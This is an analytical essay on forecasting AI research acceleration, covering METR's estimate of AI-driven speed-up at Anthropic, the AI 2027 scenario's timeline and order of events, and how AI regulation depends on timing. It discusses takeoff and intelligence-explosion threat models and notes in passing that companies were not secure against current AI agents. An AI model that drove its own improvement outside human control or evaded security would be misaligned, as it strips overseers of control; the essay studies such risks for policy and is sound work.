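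Unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it could include newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Someone who watches only public releases could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once in the spring and then returned to the old trend.

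Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's data show that progress also sped up earlier, with reasoning models, when AI was helping researchers much less. METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI still contributes mostly by assisting human researchers, and METR saw only some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

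Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. Programmers who write code faster, for example, still have to wait for experiments to run.

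METR also explained why its headline figure could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

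METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions and thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

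Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it may have wanted to be seen making fast progress. But METR's other findings make it harder to believe that the company steered the result. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for this work and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had faulted an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

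### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

The AI Futures forecasters needed to know how much AI alone was speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues estimated that it raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They started from an overall pace of 1.9 times the historical rate and attributed 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI, which gives 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7.

This claim is stronger than it may seem because it concerns the overall pace of progress, which also depends on chips, and AI can't yet make those arrive sooner. If labour and computing power for experiments mattered equally, so that progress rose with the square root of each, people would have to be 2.9 times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given this result less than a 4% chance.

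The team then tried several ways of getting from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
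| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecasters thought some of these dates might be too late, because the simple extrapolations don't account for AI speeding up its own improvement. They also thought the employee reports might be too optimistic. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the agreement between them isn't strong evidence, for the same reason as in August.

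The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. Filtering a model's runs this way is standard, and it works well if the model is roughly right and the forecasters were unsure only about its inputs. But under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs would pass the filter. Those runs tend to have extreme inputs, and in the typical one AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure was wrong, the remaining runs reached a speed-up of 1.7 for the wrong reasons and are little help in predicting what comes next. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The team looked for the reason the model had failed but came to no firm conclusion.

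### Too large or overdue

Critics who think the forecasters moved too far can point to METR's own range. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of that range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by only 1.24 times. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year. If the overall figure is 1.9 but AI accounts for only half of the increase, the result is 1.45.

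The forecasters should also take their earlier doubts into account. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to an AI speed-up of 1.7 or more, then reads a report like METR's and thinks such a report is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 29%. To reach 50%, they would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real, and a study with most of its evidence removed may not be that strong. The forecasters can reasonably answer that the 4% came from a model they never fully trusted.

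Naam objects that growth on real tasks is much slower in OpenAI's internal data, which is harder to reconcile with a speed-up across the industry. Both findings could be true, because METR studied one company and an index built from tasks that are easy to check. If so, a forecast for the leading company can still rely on Anthropic's numbers, but it becomes less safe to infer research judgement from benchmark progress.

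In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that anyone who changed their forecast a great deal because of METR's report had been wrong beforehand. Six weeks earlier, in a technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly and was surprised that METR's staff had not expected the result.

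He has a point about the timing, since most of the rise from 1 to 1.9 was public before METR published. But the earlier figures were a company's claims about itself, and employees' impressions had already proved too high, with gains of 12 times reported when progress was about twice the old rate. A forecaster who had believed every optimistic insider since 2023 would have predicted too early a date more than once. Forecasters were sensible to wait for an outsider to look at the data, as long as they then treated the result as one outsider's estimate.

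McCandlish has promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks. It will use the same data, so it can clarify METR's estimate but not confirm it independently. A similar study inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be a better check, and so would the models that Anthropic releases in the first half of 2027. If those models' scores on public benchmarks rise no faster than scores did with the models of early 2025, the November forecast will have been an overreaction.

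## Whether the sequence of events survives a change of pace

Anyone who moves a scenario's dates but keeps its order assumes that everything in it speeds up or slows down together. If AI research, chip factories, rival companies and governments all moved at two-thirds of the predicted speed, the events of AI 2027 would happen in the same order over a longer period. If AI research slowed down and governments didn't, an election that the story places after the intelligence explosion could come before it. The AI Futures Project graded its predictions in February and August 2026, which gives some evidence of how evenly events have moved.

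### How the pace multiplier works

The AI Futures Project describes its method in four steps: write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, measure how fast and adjust the forecast. The check has to come before the measurement, because the pace means nothing if events aren't following the scenario.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion two to three months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after the scenario came out, so its valuation grew at a third to a half of the predicted pace.

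The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions, with an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule and pulled the average up. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged only 53%. The project therefore averaged within each category first, which produced its headline figure of roughly 65%. It gives computing power less weight because it is much less sure how much AI capability companies will get from a given amount of computing power.

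The AI Futures Project followed July's preliminary 75% with a range of 70% to 90% in August, depending on which predictions it counted and how it averaged them. The range isn't directly comparable with February's figure because the project had dropped some expired predictions, including its benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, one of which had done very badly. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the shorter list may account for part of the apparent speed-up.

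### Stretching the story

In AI 2027, the takeoff lasts through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. The same division delays the committee's vote on whether to slow down, which the story places in October 2027, 30 months after publication.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff starts | Committee votes | Takeoff ends | Length of takeoff |
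|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the story) | January 2027 | October 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 months |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | August 2028 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | February 2029 | June 2029 | 18 months |

Raising the figure from 0.65 to 0.75 brings the end of the takeoff forward by six months. Switching between two reasonable ways of averaging the February data would have made the same difference.

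The project doesn't expect the story to stretch this evenly. In February it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow over the next few years. To estimate the effect, it chose settings for the AI Futures Model that reproduced the stretched takeoff, then added the slowdown. The takeoff now ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. It started about half a year later and ended about a year later, so it lasted two years instead of 18 months.

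Automation should have the opposite effect, since progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The model includes this speedup for software but leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would shorten the takeoff. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts at the time didn't match the stretched story either. Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029, later than the adjusted projection, but a takeoff of only about a year. Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years.

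### Which parts ran fast and which ran slow

Revenue was the best result in the February grading. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. One of the worst was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real bugs in software projects. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose 2.5 points to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and was 81% at the end of the year.

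Other forecasters also expected AI to score higher and earn less than it did. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 predicted 88% on the same test by the end of the year, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A single multiplier on the pace hides this mismatch, which affects the order of events because a company with more money can buy chips before its AI is good enough to automate research.

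The project got two different answers about time horizons from the same data. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which the authors had drawn incorrectly. The project's old and new models also give different targets. By the end of 2026, an AI on schedule for AI 2027 should have an 80% horizon of about three working weeks under the old model and about a year under the new one, which is about 17 times as long in working hours. Nobody can therefore judge whether time horizons are on pace without first choosing a model.

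The largest dispute was over *uplift*, here meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's research on AI software. Steve Newman argued in *Is AI 2027 coming true?*, on his blog Second Thoughts, that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world. He thought uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and on the project's own grading it had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. If uplift had really almost stopped, there would be no reason to expect the second half of the story, because the takeoff there consists of AI speeding up its own development.

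Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure looked worse than it was because they had set the starting value too high. The AI Futures Project explained that AI 2027 came out before METR's trial in which programmers took longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI. The project later concluded that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. In its view, uplift had risen about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower level.

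Invented numbers show how this can produce 17%. Suppose the story had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 over ten months, and the authors now think it really rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point of 1.2, uplift has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected starting point of 1.0, it has gained 0.25, or 83%. By the second measure, uplift is eight months behind the story but growing nearly as fast as predicted. A takeoff that depended on it would start late and then last about as long as the authors said. If uplift were growing at 17% of the predicted speed, the takeoff would not start until about 2035.

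Newman accepted the explanation and corrected his post. Revenue had by then moved further ahead of the prediction, and Kokotajlo argued that it is closely related to real-world capabilities. Newman was less impressed by this point. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year in the spring of 2026, which he thought extraordinarily high for such a young technology but very low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggest. He took the gap as a sign that businesses find AI hard to integrate or that its abilities are uneven. Revenue depends on both ability and adoption, so a reader can't tell from a good revenue figure which of the two is on schedule.

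By November, uplift seemed to have gone from far behind the story's pace to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated a five-month lead from METR's report. That means AI's contribution reached the story's 24-month mark after 19 months, or about 1.26 times the story's pace. The grading nine months earlier had given 0.17. The two figures come from different methods, and the later one covers a single company. Even so, nobody could have predicted the later figure from the earlier one or from the February average of 65%.

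### The story's 2026 and the real one

The February grading found most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace, although some were easy. The passages about 2026 are a better test because they were written further ahead of the events and include decisions by governments. Most of the judgements below are the AI Futures Project's own, from August.

| Passage in the story | What happened | Right event | Right order | Right time |
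|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: AI does much of the coding at the leading company, like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management | The authors call this section "very on-point" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early 2026: AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Estimates in February were lower; METR's report implies more than 50% by the autumn | Yes | Yes | Some months late |
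| Mid-2026: China's leaders begin to merge the country's AI research and direct most new chips to it | No sign of it by August | No | No | No |
| Mid-2026: the leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders | The authors doubt it, since OpenAI and Anthropic were not secure against current AI agents | Doubtful | No | Late |
| Late 2026: most people stop expecting the hype to blow over | The survey the authors track showed no rise in public attention, though they think AI has become much more prominent | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |

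The predictions about technology did better than those about politics, as they had in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The passage on China contains both kinds. Its claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, since the project put the gap at about seven months. The project also still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. But China's leaders didn't make the predicted decision, as far as could be told by the authors, who admit that they aren't experts on China.

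Much of the later plot depends on that decision. In the story, China's leaders commit to AI in mid-2026, their spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the stolen model goes to a single national project with 40% of the country's AI computing power. Chinese spies could steal a model without that commitment, but it might then go to one of several competing companies, which would have fewer chips to run it on. If METR is right, AI was contributing as much to research by November 2026 as it does in the story's spring of 2027. Unless China's leaders have committed to AI since August, that reverses the story's order, in which their commitment comes first.

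In AI 2027, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the project put the real lead in February at zero to two months. One reader objected that there was no longer a single leader, since the companies had specialised in different things. In the story, the committee mainly fears losing to China, which no American official can order to stop. If several American companies were level, the committee would also have to worry about rivals at home. The government could order them all to stop, but any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. The committee would still have to choose between racing and slowing down, but partly because of domestic competition, which a stretched version of AI 2027 would leave out.

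Accurate predictions up to the end of 2026 are also weak evidence for what comes next, so a pace multiplier measured over that period can't confirm the later part of the scenario. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025*, one commenter found nearly everything up to that point unsurprising and stopped believing the story at Agent-2, when AI begins to drive its own improvement. A reader of Newman's post made the same objection more bluntly, describing AI 2027 as two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then an enormous break. Its authors wrote in February that it would probably be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

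### Whether a later takeoff is a longer one

A delay could change the length of the takeoff as well as its date. Lifland expects a late takeoff to be slow, while Kokotajlo is partly inclined to expect a fast one because companies will have more computing power by then. In their model's February projection, which assumed slower growth in chips and staff, the later takeoff was also longer.

A takeoff depends both on how much computing power is available when it starts and on how fast the supply grows afterward. Suppose computing power triples each year until the start of 2028 and then grows by half each year. A takeoff that begins in January 2030 starts with almost seven times as much as one that begins in January 2027, but its supply grows by only half in its first year, while the earlier takeoff's supply triples. Kokotajlo's argument concerns the starting amount, and the February projection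 changed the growth rate. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also allows that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could hold back progress more than he expects, if better algorithms turn out to depend heavily on computing power.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on why the takeoff was late. If AI research has proved harder than expected, companies will have needed the extra computing power just to start the takeoff, and the later steps are likely to be harder too. If governments held AI back while chip factories kept running, the extra computing power would be available when the restrictions ended, and the takeoff could be faster than the one in the story.

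The model doesn't settle the question, partly because its developers keep changing it. In August they added the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. They then adjusted the results using their own judgement. Lifland shortened the takeoff to account for AI that designs and builds chips and automates the wider economy. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, chosen at random from two, five or ten years, or no limit. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model leaves out.

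### Events that keep their own dates

American presidents leave office on a fixed day however fast AI is moving. At 75% of the predicted pace, the committee would vote in August 2028, during an election campaign. At 65%, it would vote in February 2029, a few weeks after a new president took office. The president in the story has known about OpenBrain's most advanced model since February 2027 and has advisers from the technology industry. His successor might have campaigned against the AI companies, and would have had less time to learn what they had built. A delay of a few months that crosses an inauguration could therefore matter more than a delay of several years within one presidency.

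Chip deliveries also wouldn't necessarily slow down if AI research did. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China in mid-2026 has enough electricity for the largest single data centre in the world but is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it, so it enters the takeoff short of computing power. If AI research ran at 65% of the predicted pace and the chips arrived on time, they could be in place before the takeoff began.

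A slower pace can similarly narrow the gap in ability between rivals. Suppose a Chinese company needs six months to learn how an American model works and train its own. It will be six months behind whether AI is moving quickly or slowly. But at 65% of the predicted pace, AI makes only about four months of the story's progress in those six months, so the Chinese model would be closer in ability to the American one. If everything in the story stretched evenly, the lag would instead grow to about nine months and the difference in ability would stay the same.

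A longer story also leaves more time for the catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and serious supply problems that Lifland and Jurkovic's original forecast ruled out. If the chance of at least one of these were 10% a year, it would be 25% over the 33 months to the end of the original story and 36% over the 51 months needed at 65% of the original pace.

The order of events is most likely to hold where one event helps to cause the next. Automated coding should help to produce automated research whether it arrives in 2027 or 2032. No such causal link connects the committee's vote to a particular president, or the theft of a model to a shortage of Chinese chips. Those events fall where they do because separate processes happened to reach certain points at the same time, so a change in the speed of one can rearrange them.

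### The case that a slower story is a different story

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027, that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year they worked with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote AI 2027, on an article for Asterisk comparing their views, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

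Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests partly on their view that benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities they are named after. An AI could fix the bugs in SWE-bench better than any human and still be unable to do a software engineer's job. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

They also expect adoption to be slow even where AI works well. People in each industry have to become convinced that AI is reliable enough for a task, then build the software and working habits around it. When AI takes over one task, people move to others, and the tasks that remain unautomated limit how fast the whole process can go. They accept that AI could eventually do most cognitive work, as machines now do most physical work, but they expect people would still have plenty to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

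Neither point alone would refute AI 2027. AI 2027 is compatible with slow adoption in offices and hospitals, because in its story AI only has to take over the work of the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor's more important claim is that no company can build AGI that way. They think general ability depends on the environment as well as on the AI, so developers will have to put AI to work in the real world, see where it fails, improve it and try again. This process can go only as fast as hospitals, courts and factories allow, and faster research inside a data centre can't replace it. They therefore don't expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent.

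If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption changes the causes in the story as well as the dates, so stretching the timeline of AI 2027 would not produce the sequence they describe. In AI 2027, a company automates its research, builds a superintelligence and only then transforms the economy. In their account, AI has to spread through the economy first, and its abilities grow as a result.

Even if they are wrong about the cause, slow adoption can still affect the order. Alexander uses the term *diffusion gap* for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Suppose offices need ten years to hand over half of their work. If superintelligence arrives nine months after automated coding, as in AI 2027, most offices will not have changed yet. If it takes 15 years, the country will already have been through a decade of lost jobs, new laws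 and elections fought over AI. Such a country seems very unlikely to let a small committee of company leaders and officials decide whether to slow down, as happens in AI 2027.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but disagree about how much. They treat tests of AI research tasks as important evidence of how close companies are to automating research. They expect progress to be continuous but to speed up dramatically once AI has fully automated that work. One reader of the joint essay questioned whether real-world feedback is scarce, since millions of people already use AI and companies can learn from the results. The reader asked whether an AI would need 10 examples or 10,000 to learn to handle complicated travel bookings. If 10 are enough, the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would hardly slow progress.

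The two sides agreed on more than they expected. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several of them looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none. The essay lists 11 points of agreement, including that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Both sides thought AI might beat experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans. If anyone built such systems in the next decade, both sides agreed, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

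This makes the disagreement hard to test early, as Newman also pointed out. The world could look much the same in 2026 whether it is heading for AI 2027 or for slow adoption, so the early predictions could prove accurate in either case. Lifland replied that evidence would appear before strong AGI, but that it would need careful interpretation and people might ignore it because no single result would be decisive.

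Some of the agreement has already gone. In 2025 everyone involved thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely". A year later, Lifland and his co-authors thought AI of roughly that kind had about an even chance of arriving before 2028. METR's estimate also gives some reason to doubt the shared claim that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole process only modestly, although the essay gives no number for "modestly" and METR studied only one company.

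Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Research that people still direct but AI makes 1.7 times as fast doesn't clearly meet that description. A company that could dismiss its human researchers and keep improving its AI would come much closer, and the AI Futures Project now expects such a company in 2027.

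## Which policy choices depend on the date

A choice is *sensitive to timing* if a plausible shift in the date changes which option is best. An AI company that could make its models much harder to steal within three months should do so whether superhuman researchers arrive in 2027 or 2032. The date matters more to a government that wants to train a new profession of AI inspectors over ten years, because the first graduates may come too late. How sensitive a policy is to timing depends mostly on its cost and its *lead time*, the time between deciding on it and having it work.

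### Lead time and cost

Suppose a measure costs *c*, takes time *L* to start working, and brings a benefit *b* if it is working before a milestone that arrives at time *T*. It is worth taking when

P(T > L) × b > c

A policy is worth starting if its benefit, multiplied by the chance that it will be ready in time, exceeds its cost. For example, an inspectorate for AI companies might need three years to set up and be worth 10 if it were working before a company automated its research. One forecaster gives a 30% chance that this automation is more than three years away, and another gives 75%. The expected benefit is 3 on the first forecast and 7.5 on the second.

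| Cost of the inspectorate | Shorter forecast (expected benefit 3) | Longer forecast (expected benefit 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Act | Act |
| 5 | Don't act | Act |
| 8 | Don't act | Don't act |

The two forecasters disagree about what to do only if the cost is between 3 and 7.5. A cheap measure can be worth taking even if it will probably be too late, so expecting to have less than three years is not enough reason to reject a three-year project.

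Real forecasts show the same pattern. In the August 2026 forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a measure that starts working in January 2030 has a 50% chance of being in place before the Automated Coder arrives on Lifland's numbers, and only a little over 10% on Kokotajlo's. If the benefit is again 10, the measure is worth up to 5 to Lifland and not much more than 1 to Kokotajlo. A measure that works by January 2027 is worth up to 9 to both Kokotajlo and Halstead, and slightly more to Lifland. Although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were more than two years apart, their forecasts gave them almost no reason to disagree about the value of a measure that a government could finish in five months.

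The rule counts a late measure as worthless, which is often too harsh. If the inspectors would still be worth 4 after the milestone, their expected benefit under the shorter forecast is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so the inspectorate is worth its cost of 5 after all. The rule also assumes that the government pays only once. Keeping an emergency team on standby at a cost of 1 a year, for a benefit of 3, is good value if the milestone is two years away but not if it is ten. In that case, the longer forecast counts against acting.

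It also matters which event *T* refers to. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 but the committee votes in October, so advice that reaches it in November is too late, even though superintelligence is still a month away. Other measures have more time than the headline date suggests. In Multiplier, tlevin argues that people planning their work should ask when the most important decisions will be made, and should treat those decisions as spread over many years. He cites Greenblatt, who gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031 but places only about 15% of the importance of all decisions about AI before 2029, and 40% after 2036. On those figures, a reform that misses the milestone could still be in time for many of the decisions it was meant to improve.

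### Laws that start on fixed dates

Legislators rarely say which AI forecast they have in mind, but they implicitly rely on one whenever they set a law's start date. The table compares the timing of several legal duties with two possible milestone dates, September 2027 and 2030. The first is one of the dates that the AI Futures team's November extrapolations gave for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Duty | Starts | If the milestone arrives in September 2027 | If it arrives in 2030 |
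|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | In force | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | In force | In force |
| EU high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | Not yet | In force |
| Illinois's safety frameworks and independent audits | 1 January 2028 | Not yet | In force |
| EU high-risk duties for products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | Not yet | In force |

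New York's law is the most relevant to a takeoff in 2027. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes heavier duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours (24 in some cases), and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The last duty is directly relevant to AI 2027, where the dangerous models spend months doing research inside OpenBrain. Current state guidance calls for quarterly summaries. The story moves from Agent-4, a superhuman researcher, to its superintelligent successor in about one quarter, so regulators might get only one report during the most important part of the takeoff.

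A law can be in force without having much effect. The maximum fine in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $60 billion a year, or about $3 million every 26 minutes. The law may still work through publicity, or because companies don't want to be caught lying to a regulator, but the fines alone won't make a company give up a lead.

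Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly delays the duty to have a safety framework until 1 January 2028. Independent audits of whether companies comply begin on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. California has required published frameworks since January 2026, and a new research centre in New York will help review the frameworks that companies submit there. But if the milestone arrives in September 2027, none of the three states will yet have required a company to let an outside auditor check that it follows its framework.

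When to start is therefore a separate policy choice, and it depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the milestone arrives in 2027, spread evenly over the year. Audits that begin in January 2028 have a 40% chance of being in time, and audits that begin in July 2027 have a 70% chance. If audits that begin in time have a benefit of 10, starting six months earlier is worth an extra 3. For someone who gives 2027 only a 5% chance, it is worth an extra 0.25, which may not outweigh the drawbacks of rushing auditors who have never done the job before.

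The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties would matter less in a takeoff than its size suggests. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes these duties as covering AI used for things like hiring, lending, education and border control. A company that automates its own research isn't doing any of these. The rules for makers of general-purpose models were not postponed, and the European Commission has been able to fine those companies since August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would care more about the high-risk duties, because they expect AI's abilities to develop as it spreads through ordinary workplaces. But they expect this to take decades, so in their view a start in late 2027 or 2028 is early enough. The delay would do the most harm in a middle case, where employers and banks adopt AI very quickly over the next two years. Many of the systems they install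 during the delay would remain exempt after it ends, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

The lead time for a major law can be seven years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) traces the EU's law from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to full effect in 2028. At that pace, a law of similar size started today would take full effect around the end of 2033.

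The US laws in the "2030" column are also less certain than they look. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that by November one of the bill's sponsors wanted to let stricter state laws stand but had not released the full text. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes an objection to a different federal override, which would last three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who wants states to be able to respond to new risks. A three-year override that began in mid-2027 would cover most of the takeoff in AI 2027, but it would end about a decade before a takeoff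 in 2040.

### Triggers tied to capability

A government or company can also have a duty take effect when AI reaches a certain capability instead of on a fixed date. If AI reaches that capability in 2032 rather than 2027, the duty starts then, and nobody has to amend the rule.

AI companies' safety policies already use capability thresholds. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and METR found it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had already crossed it. As METR's uncertainty shows, it is harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold than whether January 2028 has arrived. A company and its reviewers can disagree about the same model, and the company has a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold yet.

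Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by using quantities that are easier to check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The definition depends on size rather than on tests of what the model can do. Size is an imperfect substitute for capability, because better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power.

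Revenue is an even slower trigger. Illinois also counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a newcomer that first earned enough in 2028 would not qualify until January 2029, and its audit duty would start around April. If the newcomer automated its research in the summer of 2028, the audit duty would start more than half a year too late. This delay matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already large enough to qualify, but it matters if a smaller company that comes after them finds a much better algorithm.

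Another possible measure is *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in a December 2026 roundup that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time, as a metric that might help the industry pace its progress. Base models are ones that developers haven't yet trained to be assistants, so a regulator could get a reading early in a model's development. But perplexity is a general measure, and someone would still have to work out which value corresponds to a model that can run a research programme or break into a power company.

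Even with a good measure, a trigger gives too little warning if the response takes longer than the time between the trigger and the harm. In AI 2027, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. An assessment like METR's at Anthropic, which took about 12 weeks including publication, would use up almost three of those months. The remaining six or so would be enough for a company to stop a training run it has already agreed to stop, but not to set up the three-year inspectorate, and probably not to negotiate with China from scratch.

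At 65% of the story's pace, the nine months become 14, and the time left for a response grows from about six months to 11. A policy with a trigger therefore depends little on when the takeoff starts but heavily on how fast it goes, which forecasters know even less about. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the same gap ran from three months to most of a century. If it took three months, superintelligence would arrive at about the time the assessors published.

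Choosing an earlier trigger gives more warning but also more false alarms. In the story, a 50% speed-up from AI comes nearly two years before superintelligence. If METR's estimate is right, a government that had chosen that speed-up as its trigger would already be acting. Sceptics who think progress will stall before AI can replace researchers would say the government was acting unnecessarily.

It is better to do the slow work first, because only weeks may remain after the trigger is reached, and to save only the expensive part for then. Suppose drafting rules, hiring staff and rehearsing cost 1, and the rules cost companies 6 once they apply. If there is a 30% chance that the trigger is ever reached, waiting to apply the rules lowers the expected cost from 7 to 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8.

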